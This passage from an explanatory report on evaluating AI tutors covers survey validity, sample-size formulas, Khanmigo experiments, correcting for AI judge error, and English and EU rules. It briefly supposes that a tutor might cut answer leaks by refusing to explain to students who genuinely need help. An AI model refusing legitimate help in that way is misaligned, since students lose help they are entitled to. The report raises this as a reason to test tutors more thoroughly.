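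Here s is the survey score, t is the tutoring score and a is general ability. Suppose the survey correlates at .4 with tutoring, and ability correlates at .6 with both. The partial correlation between survey and tutoring, controlling for ability, is (.4 − .36) / .64, or about .06. The survey would then predict tutoring mostly because more capable models tend to score higher on both.

For the developer baseline, researchers could predict each model's leakage from the average leakage of the same company's other models, then see whether adding the survey score reduces the error.

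### How many models the test needs

The number of models needed to detect a correlation r is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(r))² + 3

The function atanh(r), which is half the natural logarithm of (1 + r) / (1 − r), converts a correlation into a number whose sampling error is nearly normal, with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the sample size. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the correlation if it exists. For r = .3, atanh(r) is .3095, so n is ((1.96 + 0.84) / .3095)² + 3, or about 85.

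| Correlation to detect | Models needed | Chance that the higher-scoring model tutors better |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 782 | 53% |
| .3 | 85 | 60% |
| .4 | 47 | 63% |
| .5 | 29 | 67% |

The existing studies leave many questions unresolved because they tested too few models to reliably detect weaker correlations. By the same formula, a study of seven models, like OpenLearnLM, has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about .89 or higher. With 25 models, the threshold is about .53.

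Measurement noise increases the number of models a study needs. If the true correlation is .5, but reliability is .8 for the survey and only .5 for the tutoring scores, the expected correlation falls to .32 and the number of models needed rises from 29 to 77. Recording more dialogues with each model makes the tutoring scores more reliable, and is usually easier than finding 48 more models.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent, and near-copies from one developer aren't. If two versions of a model give almost the same answers and tutor almost identically, the second adds hardly any evidence. With m models from each developer, the effective number is roughly

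n / (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

where a is the correlation between survey scores of models from the same developer, and b is the same for tutoring scores. Suppose 85 models come from 17 developers, five from each, and a and b are both .8. The effective number is 85 / (1 + 4 × .64), or about 24. If each developer's models were exact copies, it would be 17, the number of developers. A researcher should therefore add new developers before adding more versions from the same ones.

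Testing one model under 85 system prompts wouldn't solve the problem, because it would show whether survey answers help a developer choose between prompts, not whether they help a school choose between models. The two questions can have opposite answers. Suppose a better prompt raises model A's survey score from 4.5 to 4.7 and its share of guided turns from 60% to 70%, and raises model B's survey score from 4.8 to 5.0 and its share of guided turns from 30% to 40%. Within each model, the higher survey score goes with better tutoring, so the survey would help either developer choose a prompt. But a school that used it to choose between the models would pick B, which guides students far less.

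## Which measurements should inform a decision to deploy

Whether a measurement is good enough depends on the decision it informs. Developers choose a base model, the general model underneath a tutoring product, and write its instructions. Schools and ministries decide whether to approve the finished product for a class. After that, someone has to monitor how it behaves with students.

### From a score to a decision

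In educational measurement, a validity argument is a method for connecting test scores to decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies a version developed by the measurement theorist Michael Kane to tests of AI models. In Kane's account, validity belongs to a particular use of a test's scores, not to the test itself. Anyone who wants to use a score first writes out the steps that lead from the score to the decision, then looks for evidence for each step.

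Suppose a school reasons that a tutor scored 4.8 out of 5 on guided discovery, so its ninth-graders can use it. That argument needs at least four steps:

1. The model would score about the same if someone repeated or reworded the survey.
2. The surveyed model had the same version and system prompt as the product.
3. Models with such scores guide students in conversation, even when the students beg for the answer.
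4. Students who get this kind of guidance learn more than they would without the tutor.

A researcher can check the first step in an afternoon, and the company can answer the second. But no published study has directly tested the third, and the conclusion depends on it. A test with simulated students measures the tutoring itself, so it doesn't rely on the survey's ability to predict tutoring. Its results apply only if real students press the tutor in roughly the way the simulated ones did.

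| Measurement | Time and cost | Can support | Can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of the model | Hours, very cheap | Spotting odd positions and changes between versions | How often it guides or leaks |
| Knowledge test | Hours, very cheap | Ruling out models that get the subject wrong | Whether a model that knows the answer will withhold it |
| Simulated lessons | Days, usually affordable | Comparing prompts and shortlisted models under pressure | How real students will respond |
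| Coded real transcripts | Weeks, needs consent and human coders | Estimating leak rates in actual use | Whether students learned |
| Learning trial | Months, expensive | Deciding whether a product helps students learn | How later versions will do |

### Choosing a base model

A developer may start with dozens of candidate models, so it makes sense to use quick tests first. Knowledge tests can eliminate models that would teach mistakes. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 2,228 questions based on American science standards. The questions measure knowledge of science but not the ability to teach it. Several smaller models did well, and size didn't consistently predict the score, which is useful to a school that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep student data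 private.

A test that every model passes doesn't help you choose between them. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (2026) used Nepal's school curriculum to test several models. All of them got a perfect score for avoiding harmful content, but they did worse at explaining things clearly and making the material relevant to local students.

Tests of written teaching tasks are closer to tutoring, but their scoring can hide serious failures. In *How capable is AI in language education?*, Edgell, Pattis and Knight (2026) describe 1,000 language-teaching tasks that more than 200 educators helped validate. They acknowledge that their test, like other single-reply tests, doesn't measure what happens over a dialogue. Few of their scoring criteria penalize bad behavior, so an inappropriate reply barely affects a model's overall score, even though a school might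 reasonably reject a tutor because of a few such replies.

The developer should therefore put a shortlist through simulated lessons, which needn't cost much. In the GRE trial described earlier, Northcutt and colleagues found that a session with an AI tutor, including an hour of tutoring, cost between $0.067 and $21.24, depending on the model. At the same price per dialogue, 200 test dialogues would cost between about $13 and $4,250, plus the cost of the simulated student and the coding. Most test dialogues are much shorter than an hour, so the true cost should be lower.

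### Writing the instructions

In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, Khan Academy, an American nonprofit, describes how it tests its AI tutor, Khanmigo (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026). One test uses 63 real conversations in which Khanmigo gave away the final answer. Before releasing a new prompt or model, developers can use it to generate the next reply in each conversation and count how many replies give away the answer.

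The set works well as a quick check, but it covers only one reply per conversation. Khan Academy chose these conversations because the tutor had leaked in them, and a model's replies vary, so even an unchanged tutor would probably leak in fewer than 63 of them on a second run. That drop could be mistaken for an improvement, so a fair test would run the old version again alongside the new one.

Khan Academy relies more on live experiments, which randomly assign real conversations to different versions for one or two weeks. Its main measure for practice exercises is how often students get the next question right without asking Khanmigo for help. The table gives the results of five experiments. A dash means that Udeshi and colleagues listed no statistically significant change.

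| Change to Khanmigo | Giving away the answer | Next question right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o as the tutor | −97% | – |
| Less guidance from the component that checks math | −86% | – |
| Information on how well the student knows the skill | −55% | – |
| Review of earlier skills, with a worked example | – | +2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o in the component that checks math | – | +3.4% |

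Some changes greatly reduced leaks and others helped students on the next question, but none of these changes significantly affected both. So a leak rate is a poor substitute for measuring learning, at least over such a short period. The experiments may have missed small effects, and both improvements on the next question were barely significant. The same student could also get different versions in different conversations, so the experiments can't show how a version affects learning over a term.

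Udeshi and colleagues say that their intuition often didn't match the results, which is a good reason to test prompts instead of judging them by how they read. A survey can help weed out bad drafts, but a developer who keeps rewriting the prompt until the survey score rises may only be teaching the model to answer the survey. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* gives the same warning about any measure that becomes a training target. This also applies to leak tests, so developers should keep some problems and simulated students out of the tuning and use them only for the final check.

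### Approving a product for a class

A school approves a whole product, including the system prompt, any extra checks and the screen students see. Tests of the base model don't cover these, so the school should ask for results from the product itself. Simulated lessons can show whether the product gives in under pressure. According to *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026), simulations aren't enough to reveal problems with trust and usability that appear only in real use, but studies with real students tend to be small and short.

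A learning trial provides the strongest evidence, but comparing two tutors takes many students. The number needed in each group is about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

where d is the difference in learning between the groups, in standard deviations, and 1.96 and 0.84 mean the same as before. Northcutt and colleagues found a difference of about .38 between AI tutoring and unrelated videos, which a trial could detect with about 109 students per group. Two decent tutors may differ by only .1, and detecting that would take 1,568 per group. If the trial assigns whole classes instead of individual students, it needs more still.

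Northcutt and colleagues invited about 70,000 students to a two-month trial. Six AI tutors individually met the trial's standard for equivalence with human tutors, including the cheapest, Google's Gemma 4 31B, which cost about seven cents a session. The researchers did not correct for testing many tutors separately, so one or two may have passed by chance.

An individual school can't run such a trial, and even a ministry can't run one for every new version. But a ministry could occasionally run a large trial with several tutors and check whether cheaper measurements, such as leak rates, identify the tutors that students learn most from. A school can run a small pilot with a quiz that students take without AI. The pilot won't detect modest differences in learning, but it can show that students are confused, bored or getting their homework done for them.

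### Watching it in use

Students change their behavior after a tutor launches. Udeshi and colleagues report that when Khanmigo becomes better at withholding answers, students quickly find new ways to get them, which undoes some of the improvement. A tutor is therefore likely to give away answers more often a few months after launch than it did in tests before launch.

How students use the tutor's help also matters. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) analyzed 10,235 code submissions from a course with AI tutors and found differences in student engagement with feedback that scores for the feedback's quality didn't capture. The European Commission's *Friend or foe?* (2026) concludes that students learn more when they engage constructively with generative AI and less when they accept its output at face value. A school that logs only the tutor's messages would miss how students respond to them.

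Most schools would need an AI judge to check so many conversations, and its errors matter most when leaks are rare. Khan Academy's judge misses 29% of leaks and wrongly flags 3% of cases without one. If t is the true leak rate, the judge flags

flagged rate = t × (1 − .29) + (1 − t) × .03

With a true rate of 2%, it flags about 4.4% of cases, and two-thirds of those are false alarms. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

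t = (flagged rate − .03) / (1 − .29 − .03)

Khan Academy also adjusts its results for judge errors. A school without a statistician can at least read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations.

### What a survey is still good for

Surveys are useful for questions on which reasonable people disagree. A leak test can count how often a tutor gives away an answer, but people disagree about the correct reply to a student who says she feels stupid. A survey can quickly show whether a model's answers favor comforting her directly or sending her to a teacher. A school can compare those answers with its policy and, if they conflict, test the tutor with simulated students who are upset.

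Running the same survey before and after an update can also reveal a change. Suppose a model chose a hint over a full solution in 80% of forced choices last month and chooses it in 50% now. Nobody knows what this drop means for its leak rate, but it is a good reason to rerun the simulated lessons. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes the related point that a test sensitive to meaningful changes can be useful even when it measures general ability poorly. However, the tutoring could get much worse while the survey answers stay the same. Khanmigo's leaks fell by 97% when Khan Academy changed the model, so a change in the other direction could be just as large. A developer should repeat the simulated lessons after every major update, whatever the survey shows.

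A high survey score can mislead buyers if a company presents it as assurance. A claim that a tutor "agrees with 98% of expert teaching principles" sounds like a safety certificate, especially to a buyer with no time to ask how it was measured. Li and colleagues caution that exam scores can't establish readiness, and this applies at least as strongly to survey scores. A company that publishes a survey score should also publish, next to it, how often the tutor gives away answers when students press for them.

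### What governments ask for

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for England, mainly for companies that supply schools. Most of its teaching standards concern how products behave. Products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. A general chatbot like the one in StudyChat, which gave complete solutions in over half its replies, would not meet these standards.

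The Department also expects products to report to teachers how often students ask the AI to do their thinking for them, and how often it complies. A school should ask for these reports, because they are close to a leak rate from real use. Companies should test new versions before release and support their claims with "robust and transparent evidence." They should also publish a plan for monitoring the product's effects on children's development, including the outcomes they will measure.

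But the Department sets no maximum leak rate and doesn't require a test with insistent students or a learning trial. Companies also have to decide for themselves what counts as a genuine attempt, including whether typing a random number does. The Department is working with Oxford researchers on examples of what the standards mean in practice, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined products and conversations to illustrate them.

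Rules about behavior can also conflict with evidence about learning. In one Khanmigo experiment, tutoring that included a worked example slightly improved students' results on the next question, but the Department discourages complete worked examples by default. The Department allows exceptions for reviewing prior knowledge, which would probably cover this case.

The Department expects products to detect distress and always direct the student to human help. It also tells developers to avoid anything that cultivates a personal relationship. Some experts in Autenrieth's study also wanted the AI to refer students to a person. If GPT-5.1 leans towards emotional responsiveness, as Autenrieth suggests, an English school should check how a tutor built on it responds to an upset child.

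The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest obligations on "high-risk" systems, which probably won't include most AI tutors. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude tutoring systems that give students feedback and guidance. A learning assistant becomes high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports with grades that teachers use to decide final grades, as does a system that a school uses to place students in beginner or advanced classes.

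The EU AI Act classifies an AI tutor as high-risk based on whether it affects a student's grades or path through school, not on how well it teaches. A tutor that gives away every answer could avoid the high-risk rules if it affects neither. Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, test and document the system, and allow for human oversight, but they don't have to show that students learn.

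These obligations aren't in force yet for education. An amendment moved the start date from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) by the law firm Orrick. The technical standards that would help companies comply are also late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The guidelines are still a non-binding draft, and the newsletter *EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

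The Act has banned emotion recognition in education institutions since February 2025, except for medical and safety reasons, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. A European school should therefore ask whether and how an AI tutor tries to infer students' feelings. The school can learn this better from the company's technical documents than from any survey or simulated lesson.

### Choosing between two tutors

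Suppose a school is choosing between two AI tutors. Tutor A scores 4.8 out of 5 on a survey about guided discovery, and tutor B scores 4.5. The school also runs 200 dialogues with each, in which simulated students repeatedly ask for the answer. Tutor A gives away the answer in 42 dialogues (21%) and tutor B in 12 (6%).

For a leak rate p in n dialogues, the 95% interval extends about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

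on either side. That is 5.6 percentage points for A and 3.3 for B, so A's true rate is probably between 15% and 27%, and B's between 3% and 9%. The difference of 15 points has an interval from about 8 to 22. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for B's lower rate, and the school has no good reason to let a survey gap of 0.3 outweigh it.

The intervals assume 200 independent dialogues. If the school used 20 math problems ten times each, some problems may invite leaks more than others. With a correlation of .3 between dialogues on the same problem, 200 dialogues carry about as much information as

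200 / (1 + 9 × .3) = 54

independent ones. The margins grow to 10.9 points for A and 6.3 for B, and the interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 points. B still looks better, but the school knows much less about how much better. Using more problems, with fewer dialogues on each, would help more than repeating the same 20.

If an AI judge with the same error rates as Khan Academy's coded the dialogues, the corrected leak rates would be about 26% for A and 4% for B. Nearly half of B's 12 flagged dialogues would be false alarms. Someone at the school should read all 54 flagged dialogues and a sample of the rest, because the judge may make different mistakes with each tutor.

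The school should then find out whether B leaks less because it refuses to help. It could run another 100 dialogues with simulated students who have made an honest attempt and need an explanation. If B refuses to explain in 40 of these and A in 5, B may be a worse choice for students who are stuck, even though it leaks less. A math teacher should also look for wrong explanations, which a leak count doesn't measure.

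Both companies should confirm that students will get the same version and system prompt that were tested. If B passes these checks, the school could try it with one or two classes for a few weeks, read some of the conversations and give a quiz that students take without AI. If A's developer announces a fix in the meantime, the school should test it on new problems, because the developer may have tuned the tutor on the old ones.
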